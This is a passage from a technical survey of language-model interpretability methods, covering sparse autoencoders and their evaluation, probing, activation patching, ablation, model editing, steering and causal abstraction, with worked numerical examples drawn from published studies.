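SAEs can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to label by hand, so a language model usually labels them. In a typical procedure, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE, collected up to 15 passages that most activated each latent, and prompted GPT-4o-mini to write a short description of it. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and had it identify which ones did. The latent's score is the accuracy of these answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

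Other scores differ in what the second model predicts. In "fuzzing", the model receives passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether they are the ones that activated the latent. In "simulation", the original method and the one that takes the most compute, the model predicts the latent's value at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

Labeling a latent from the sentences that activate it most strongly can be misleading. Suppose a latent is strongly active on 100 sentences about contracts and weakly active on 10,000 other sentences in formal prose. The top 15 sentences will all be about contracts, so the label will be "contracts", which is wrong for 99% of the sentences that activate the latent. Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT in 2021, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites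 their work as a case of illusory concepts in individual neurons. Smith and colleagues report that weak activations of SAE latents often don't seem interpretable.

Some labels are wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

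A label can also be too broad even if it fits every test passage. Another latent in the same model was labeled "mentions of living rooms", and it detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the sentences were translated into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Randomly chosen test passages would hardly ever mention a living room in French, so they would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

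Averaging the scores over latents can also make an uninterpretable SAE look interpretable. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which almost every latent detects one particular pair of adjacent words, while a few uninterpretable latents do all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, so they recommend weighting each latent's score by how often the latent is active, which would expose the problem.

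### What SAEs have achieved

The first SAEs for language models, trained on small transformers in 2023, had latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers then scaled the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Many latents have recognisable meanings, and Smith and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of SAEs, see far more structure in them than chance would produce.

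Changing latents can also change a model's answers in a targeted way. In the RAVEL benchmark, a researcher replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo" and decodes the result back into the stream. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.72–0.74 at most sparsity levels.

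Kantamneni and colleagues list a few practical successes. SAEs helped researchers find and remove a bias in a classifier, identify unwanted features in a model that rates answers, and stop a model from writing regular expressions when few labelled examples were available. But each study examined a single case, and some compared the SAE with weak alternatives. Simply deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well on the classifier task too.

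### Plausible latents in untrained networks

If interpretable latents are evidence of what a model has learned, a network that has learned nothing should not have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on several of the open Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the normal models and on three randomised versions:

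- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original embedding and unembedding matrices

As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. They then sampled 100 latents per SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score a label for each.

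In the larger models, fuzzing scores for trained and randomised networks were very similar, while the control stayed close to chance. Measures of copying accuracy were often similar too. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers.

The latents in random networks were simpler. One in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the token "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, simulators or Asics shoes. Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity by calculating how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in randomised models. Only the trained models had latents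 that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

A random network can produce such latents because it preserves structure already in its input. If an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, h = Σ aⱼfⱼ, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wh = Σ aⱼ(Wfⱼ), which has the same sparse coefficients aⱼ along new directions. Each token starts with its own embedding, so even random layers carry the token's identity forward. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random MLPs may also make activations look sparser, but they leave open whether this effect or the preserved structure matters more in transformers.

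The "trainers" latent therefore correctly describes something the activation encodes, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned to compute anything. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models, but argue that the average label score can't show it.

### Random directions in trained networks

Korznikov and colleagues left the model intact and randomised the SAE. In one version, "frozen decoder", the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trained. In "frozen encoder", the directions that determine which inputs activate each latent stayed random instead. A third version, "soft-frozen", let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or above.

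The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained ones on every standard test of Gemma 2 2B. With 160 latents active on average, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance in activations and its soft-frozen version explained 79%. Label accuracy was 0.90 for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. On RAVEL, the soft-frozen version did as well as the fully trained SAE or slightly better.

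These results are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem, because a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Learned directions clearly help with reconstructing activations and editing them. When the decoder directions were frozen, the explained variance fell to 58% and the RAVEL score to 0.57–0.62. The frozen encoder gave 60% and 0.63, and only about 30% of its latents had a label accuracy above 0.7.

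The SAE versions differed least on probing, which picks the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. At 225 active latents, the normal and frozen-decoder SAEs both scored 0.70, and the frozen-encoder SAE scored 0.65. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, for which they knew the true features. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them very common, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK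 recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

The artificial data have more active features per dimension than a real stream, with one for every 5 dimensions, compared with one active latent for every 14 in the Gemma experiment. They also lack the correlations found among real features. Still, TopK's near-perfect result shows that the correct directions could be recovered from these data, and that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding them.

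Before this work, high scores for copying, labelling, probing and editing counted as evidence that an SAE had found the model's features. Now a new SAE should also beat its own frozen versions by a clear margin. Other 2026 papers, including *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, also examine the tests and the reliability of SAEs.

### Comparisons with ordinary probes

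SAEs can be tested more practically by checking whether they help with a task that people care about for other reasons. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing, because a probe built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

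Choosing the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have been unfair, so the study simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. It then measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the test score. Under normal conditions, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

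SAEs gave no consistent improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes, although the researchers had expected them to do better under difficult conditions like these. They also didn't beat logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong, or when the test data differed systematically from the training data, as in the French living rooms example. Across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

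An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes. It compared probes on each latent's maximum over all tokens in a passage with probes on each raw stream coordinate's maximum. But a maximum makes little sense for raw coordinates, which seldom have meanings of their own. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using the maximum beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks. The share fell to 8.7% when the alternatives included a probe that learned which tokens to attend to. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as "substantially more negative" than in an earlier version of the work.

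Smith and colleagues ran a similar test on a safety problem, detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with around 20 latents fit it, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

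These results don't prove that the latents are wrong. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as one feature, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of features might improve probes only slightly. But for detecting a known concept, an ordinary probe takes less compute and usually works at least as well. In an early update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling SAEs and studying their basic properties as its two main goals. After the harmful-request experiment and similar results elsewhere, the team gave that research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

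### Absorption, splitting and missing information

Part of the problem is that the loss rewards short descriptions, which may not match the features the model uses. Suppose a model represents "starts with E" by a direction a and "elephant" by a perpendicular direction b, both of length 1. At the token "elephant", the stream contains a + b. Two separate latents would each have the value 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single "elephant" latent that points along a + b reconstructs the stream equally well with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The "starts with E" latent can then be zero on "elephant" but still active on "egg" and "eagle", for example if it reads along a − b.

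Researchers call this feature absorption. The remaining latent looks like a detector for words starting with E, and its most active examples support that label, but it has exceptions that nobody would guess. TopK and L0 penalties also encourage absorption, because they favour one active latent over two. Smith and colleagues credit Matryoshka SAEs with substantial progress on absorption, but the artificial test shows that they can still miss most features.

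A related problem is feature splitting, where a small SAE may have one latent for mathematics while a larger one has separate latents for algebra, geometry and proofs. The loss doesn't determine which size gives the model's real units. Paulo and Belrose (2025) also report that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when their random starting values differ. If two dictionaries describe the same activations about equally well, we can't tell from the activations alone whether either is the model's own.

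SAEs also leave out part of the stream h, which equals ĥ + ε, where ε is the part the SAE failed to copy. A list of active latents contains no information about ε. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes for harmful requests on ĥ instead of h. The AUROC fell by 0.002 on ordinary test data and by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks, where the proportion of pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from about 0.1% to about 5%. The missing part evidently matters most when the data change, which is when a safety monitor is most needed.

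### Finding concepts nobody asked about

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues reply to the negative results. They argue that SAEs have done badly when the researcher supplies the concept, as in probing, but are well suited to finding concepts the researcher doesn't already know, such as what biases a model's output or which properties of medical records predict health outcomes.

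While Smith and colleagues were preparing their harmful-request data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked and found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed the data before training any probes, and doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The fix probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution.

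Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with SAEs, but then reproduced them without SAEs. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one of the best latents for telling the two apart responded mainly to punctuation, which was useful because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation.

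Their other example is more favourable to SAEs. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models found that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also revealed the problem, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Unlike the regression, which was trained on the wrong labels, the SAE learned its latent without using labels.

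An SAE also offers many separate leads, while a simple probe gives one direction that may mix several causes. Imperfect latents matter less for discovery, because a researcher can check each lead in the data. The distinction between discovery and detection therefore seems sound, though the evidence that SAEs are better at discovery still comes from a few cases.

### Knockoff tests

Anyone who searches thousands of latents for a connection to some concept will find latents that seem related by chance. If none of 32,768 latents were related to sentiment, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 1,600 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method.

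For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the labels. A logistic regression then predicts the labels from all the latents and knockoffs together. If βⱼ is the weight of latent j and β̃ⱼ the weight of its knockoff,

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A useful latent should have a large positive W. For a useless one, the latent and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t. The method selects all latents above the smallest t for which

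(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the acceptable proportion of false discoveries. With q = 0.1, for example, 30 latents above t and 2 below −t would just meet this limit, since (1 + 2)/30 = 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia 70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He kept the 512 most active of 32,768 latents and selected 129 of them at q = 0.1. He concludes that about a quarter of the 512 carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious.

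The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. A latent for French text may represent a real feature and still be irrelevant to film reviews. Two latents that carry the same information may also both fail the test, because neither adds much to the other. The other 32,256 latents were not tested.

The guarantee on false discoveries requires knockoffs that match the true distribution of the latents, but Enkhbayar generates them as if that distribution were Gaussian. SAE latents are never negative and usually zero, so the match is poor and the true error rate could exceed 10%.

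Selecting latents with knockoffs is still better than picking the ones that look most convincing. But the test only relates latents to labels, so any of the 129 it selected may have no effect on Pythia's output. Checking this would require changing those latents and seeing whether the output changes.

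## Interventions: testing what the model uses

Changing part of the residual stream during a run and observing the output gives stronger evidence that the model uses that part than a probe's accuracy or a latent's label does. The evidence is still imperfect because later layers respond to the change, and the changed vector may be one that no text would produce.

### Ablation, patching and steering

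Ablation removes a component or a direction. If an attention head normally adds the vector a to the stream, the researcher replaces a with some other vector ã and lets the rest of the model run:

effect of ablation = logit(with ã) − logit(with a)

Researchers ablate an attention head by replacing its output with zero, its average output, or its output on a randomly chosen prompt (resample ablation). To remove a direction v of length 1 from the residual stream h, they replace h with h − (v·h)v, as in the amnesic probing experiments.

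Activation patching takes the replacement from a specific second prompt and needs three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted one with a single activation copied from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation carried information about the landmark that later layers can use. Patching can also be limited to one direction:

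h_patched = h_corrupted + (v·h_clean − v·h_corrupted) v

This sets the reading along v to its clean value and leaves all perpendicular readings unchanged. Swapping J-lens coordinates works on the same principle.

Steering adds a chosen vector, often at every token, with a strength α that the researcher sets:

h_steered = h + αv

The vector might be a difference of class means, a token's lens vector or the decoder direction of a sparse autoencoder latent.

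Researchers often score a patch by the logit difference (LD) between the two answers, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

restored share = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching. The restored share is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 1/2. The difference favors "Paris" again, but by less than in the clean run. The shares of different components need not add up to 1, because the components can depend on one another.

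### Sufficiency and necessity

Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to recover the answer. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary, and a component can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose two heads detect the Eiffel Tower, and a later neuron makes "Paris" more likely if at least one of them is active. Restoring one head in the corrupted run brings back the whole answer, so that head is sufficient. Corrupting it in the clean run changes nothing because the other head is still active, so it is not necessary. If the neuron instead requires both heads, restoring one has no effect and corrupting one destroys the answer, so each head is necessary but not sufficient.

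Either result also depends on the pair of prompts. "Is in" appears in both prompts above, so a head that only detects that the answer should be a location has the same output in both runs. Patching that head has no effect, even if the model could not answer without it.

### The choice of corruption and metric

Seemingly minor choices can change which components look important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared several of these choices, including how to corrupt the prompt, always restoring clean values in corrupted runs. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key words, while others replace those words with similar ones, such as "Colosseum" in place of "Eiffel Tower". In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the importance of the MLPs around layer 16. The peak was hardly visible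 with swapped words and, depending on the settings, two to five times higher with noise.

Their second task, indirect object identification, shows why noise can mislead. The model completes a sentence such as "After Mary and John arrived, John handed the keys to" with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Wang and others had earlier found that certain heads in GPT-2 Small signal the position of the repeated name. Later heads, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

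On normal sentences, the name movers gave an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the name movers gave 26% to one of the two names and 21% to the other. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept the usual pattern but made "John" the correct answer. Restoring the heads that signal position then recovered 104% of the logit difference after the swap, but only 49% after noise. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism the experiment was meant to locate.

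Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but the concern also applies to ablation. Setting a head's output to zero may produce a stream unlike any the later layers received in training. If so, the model's errors partly reflect the unfamiliar input, as well as the loss of what the head contributed. Swapping words avoids this problem in the prompts themselves, because both are ordinary text, but patching one component still combines activations from two texts.

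The choice of metric also affects which heads are detected. Two heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of the correct name. After the swap, the model gave the original name a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of 2.7 points. One of the two heads caused a drop of 2.2 points and went undetected. Both were detected using the logit difference, which has no lower limit. The logit difference is also unaffected by heads that raise the scores of all names equally.

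Some studies patch several neighbouring layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching 3, 5 or 10 MLPs together was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. A peak found this way reflects the combined effect of the whole group of layers, not the middle layer alone.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, measuring logit differences and patching single layers first. They also advise corrupting different words and comparing the results. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers, while changing the two names at the start of the sentence revealed all three. Even then, finding the whole mechanism took manual work and path patching, which limits a patch to chosen connections between components.

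### When later layers compensate

A component can matter in normal runs even if removing it hardly changes the output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, like the shares in the toy table in the first section. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

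For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation should also disrupt layers that rely on the missing output. When the researchers ablated the attention sublayer at layer 18 on one prompt, the attention sublayer at layer 20 contributed more than usual to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if a layer normally contributes 2 points to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only 0.6.

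McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with an output y = x + f, where x is the ablated component and f is the response of later layers. Suppose x is normally 2. If f is a backup that is normally 0 but becomes 2 when x is ablated, y is 2 with or without x. If f always cancels x, y is 0 with or without x. Ablating x doesn't change the output in either case, but x normally supplies the answer only in the first.

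Some researchers had suspected that models learn such backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. The researchers who studied this model suggest that training itself may occasionally break components, but they have not tested this. Because of such backups, an ablation with a small effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Measuring how the direct effects of later layers change, as these researchers did, can show whether those layers compensated.

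Layers also cancel part of one another's output in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between what each pair of layers adds to the stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart did not. The pattern did not appear in untrained models or in the GPT-2 and Phi families.

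To test whether one layer causes the next to respond, researchers multiplied the first layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before it reached the next layer. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer wrote in the opposite direction. When the factor was 0, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. This resembles the compensation in Chinchilla.

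They also used Jacobians to see how a layer responds to a small change Δ in its input. If the layer responds with λΔ, the stream after it contains

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

The change disappears when λ = −1 and grows by half when λ = 0.5. In layers that showed the cancelling pattern, λ clustered around these two values for the main directions of the previous layer's contribution. The method measures only the part of the response along Δ, so a change that disappears along Δ may still reappear along other directions.

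Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. They haven't tested this explanation, but their measurements support the objection Hewitt raised in the first section to predicting the effect of an added vector by simple addition.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Patching one direction is more precise than patching a whole component, but it can produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

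0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first hidden value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

In a run with x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and in a run with x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But the patch left h₃ unchanged. It used the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to set h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces.

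Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it has the desired effect. They searched for the signal that gives the position of the repeated name, first in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and then in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the model tends to give the wrong name.

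| Patch | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron values cannot affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked, including the one that kept only the part of the direction that the name movers' query matrices read.

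Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that such results are illusions and attribute them to the geometry of the network. They argue that the test would also reject good explanations. In the tiny network, the obviously correct direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5, so the correct direction would fail the test.

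This counterexample is not convincing, because Makelov's method patches along directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the failure worse, but rescaling the correct direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), to length 1 gives an output of 5, so it passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the network has a single output and the part of any direction that affects it always points the same way. The tiny network is useful for illustrating how a dormant pathway works, but not for checking whether the test detects one.

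Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that this standard is too strict, because several components carry the signal and three with an effect of this size would together change the answer. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu's group repeated the search and got the right change in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the MLP.

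Makelov's group found the best evidence that the MLP direction is misleading without splitting it into parts. They replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, searched again, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A search that succeeds on random weights can't show that the model learned to represent the name's position in that MLP. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because any signal passing between layers at one position has to go through it but can bypass an MLP.

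### Finding a fact and editing it

*ROME*, a method for editing facts, was based on the idea that if patching locates where a model stores a fact, that is the best place to change it. Meng and others used causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores clean activations and measures the probability of the correct answer. The largest average effects were in early-to-middle MLPs, so ROME edits one of these. It changes the MLP's output matrix W to W + abᵀ, where the vectors a and b are chosen to make the MLP produce a new output for a given subject. For example, the edited model might complete "Paris is located in" with a country other than France.

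In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and how much a ROME edit at the same layer raised the probability of the new answer. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

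These figures partly reflect how little variation tracing had to explain, since ROME's edits achieved over 96% of the possible increase in every layer tested except the last. Causal tracing also relies on noise, probabilities and groups of layers, the choices that Zhang and Nanda warn about. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other localisation methods, editing methods and measures of success. In another editing task, which they designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the edit must restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing predicted success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

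Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that a ROME edit in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL has nearly the same effect as changing the MLP's neuron values along one direction. Almost all of the effect depended on the part of that direction that the original output matrix maps to zero. The edit can therefore create a new path to the answer, whether or not the MLP stored the old fact. Hase's results show that a successful edit is poor evidence for where the information is, because an edit elsewhere would often have worked too. They don't show that causal tracing is wrong about the location.

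### How reliable steering is

Steering shows that a vector can change behaviour, but its average effect can hide large differences between prompts, as happened with patching in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Patching the whole activation removed 123.6% of the logit difference on average but changed the answer in only 54.8% of cases. Patching along the direction found by DAS removed 140.7% on average and changed the answer in 74.8% of cases. Anyone who uses steering to control a model should therefore report how often it works as well as its average effect.

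Success also depends on the layer and the type of vector, as the logit-lens and J-lens directions in Gemma 3 4B showed. Steering may also need to be extremely strong. Patrawala and colleagues cite work in which steering along a sparse autoencoder feature needed up to ten times the feature's highest observed value. They suspect that the vector must overcome the next layer's tendency to cancel it, because this cancellation began to weaken once they had more than doubled a layer's contribution. They propose steering along directions that the next layer does not cancel, but have not tried it. Steering this strongly also moves the stream far from anything the model produces by itself, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence of what the direction normally does.

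To be useful in practice, steering has to compete with prompting and fine-tuning. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering a model towards a given concept while it follows an instruction, found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result was partly due to the choice of latents. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the weight matrices. But this improvement depends on labelled examples, and the main attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they could be used without any.

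A vector that fixes one behaviour can damage others. *PatchBench* (2026) is designed to measure this. It takes prompts on which a particular model has failed a safety check, applies a steering method, and then tests the model on similar prompts and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Without the similar prompts, a method that makes the model refuse everything on a topic would seem to fix every failure. The evaluation covers four steering methods on four small open models, with 50 failures per model.

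### What it means to implement an algorithm

The interventions so far test whether a component or direction matters, while causal abstraction tests whether a network works like a simpler algorithm whose steps a person can follow. Two algorithms can give the same output for every input but use different intermediate steps, so the researcher has to change those steps in the network and check whether its output changes as the algorithm's would under the same change.

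Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then S + c. An interchange intervention uses two inputs. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which S = 3 and the answer is 6. The source input is (4, 0, 7), for which S = 4. If we replace the base value of S with the source value, the algorithm gives 4 + 3 = 7.

The researcher then does the same in the network by copying the part of the activation thought to represent S from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 7, the result fits the algorithm. If the network instead computed b + c first, its intermediate value on the source input would be 7, and copying that value would give 1 + 7 = 8.

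An alignment matches the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations. Interchange intervention accuracy measures the quality of an alignment as the percentage of tested interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. DAS finds an alignment by learning a rotation of the activation space, so that each variable has its own subspace. Researchers then test the alignment on new inputs.

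Wu and colleagues applied this to the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm first determines whether the repeated name comes first in the sentence, then outputs the other name. They looked for the result of the first step along one direction at the last token in GPT-2 Small. Accuracy was about 11% in the stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of the layer's attention, and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. The attention at layer 8 therefore adds most of the signal. No single head in that layer scored above zero, so the signal seems to depend on several heads together.

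A high accuracy can be uninformative. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this training may have found only a direction that makes the model give the source's answer. Such a result fits an algorithm with the single step "return the answer", which describes any model that returns answers. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. Even then, a second algorithm might fit equally well, so high accuracy does not establish identifiability.

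### Why the alignment needs a restriction

The definition of causal abstraction allows the alignment to be nonlinear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the alignment can be any function. A perfect match would then not show anything about how the network works.

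The addition example shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are digits and the network stores them at some layer as the single number 100a + 10b + c. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 123, and the source input (4, 0, 7) gives 407. Because the activation is a single number, a linear alignment can only replace all of it. The network then continues from 407 and outputs 11, although the algorithm predicts 7.

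A non-linear alignment can split 123 into its digits and rewrite them as a + b = 3, b = 2 and c = 3. It replaces the 3 for a + b with the source's 4, which makes a equal to 2, and writes 223 back into the network. The network outputs 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, as predicted. But this would happen even if the network's later layers added b and c first. The alignment itself computed a + b, so the successful prediction is not evidence that the network computes it.

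Requiring a linear alignment, as DAS does, prevents the alignment from implementing the algorithm itself. The result is then informative, but the conclusion that the network behaves like the algorithm assumes that the network represents its variables in linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the linear restriction, researchers have no principled way to trade off the alignment's complexity against its accuracy. Large probes pose the same problem because they can learn a task by themselves.

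The restriction to linear alignments can also make a search miss a real mechanism. In the modular division experiment by Saurez and colleagues, an MLP could decode the answer from activations on which a linear classifier mostly failed. A linear alignment could easily miss a variable that a network stores this way. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use an algorithm, unless there are independent reasons to expect linear storage at that point in the network.

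## Does the Jacobian lens find the steps of a model's reasoning?

A lens can show a plausible intermediate concept that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses a concept, a researcher can replace it with another and see whether the answer changes to match. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 study that introduced the J-lens, reports this test on several of Anthropic's Claude models. Some of its results follow almost directly from the definition of the lens, but the most important ones don't.

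### The J-space and the coordinate swap

The J-lens has one vector per token, and together these vectors usually span the whole stream, so almost any activation is some weighted sum of them. The J-space is much smaller because it allows only a few vectors at a time, with non-negative weights:

J-space = { Σ aᵢvᵢ : every aᵢ ≥ 0, at most k of them non-zero }

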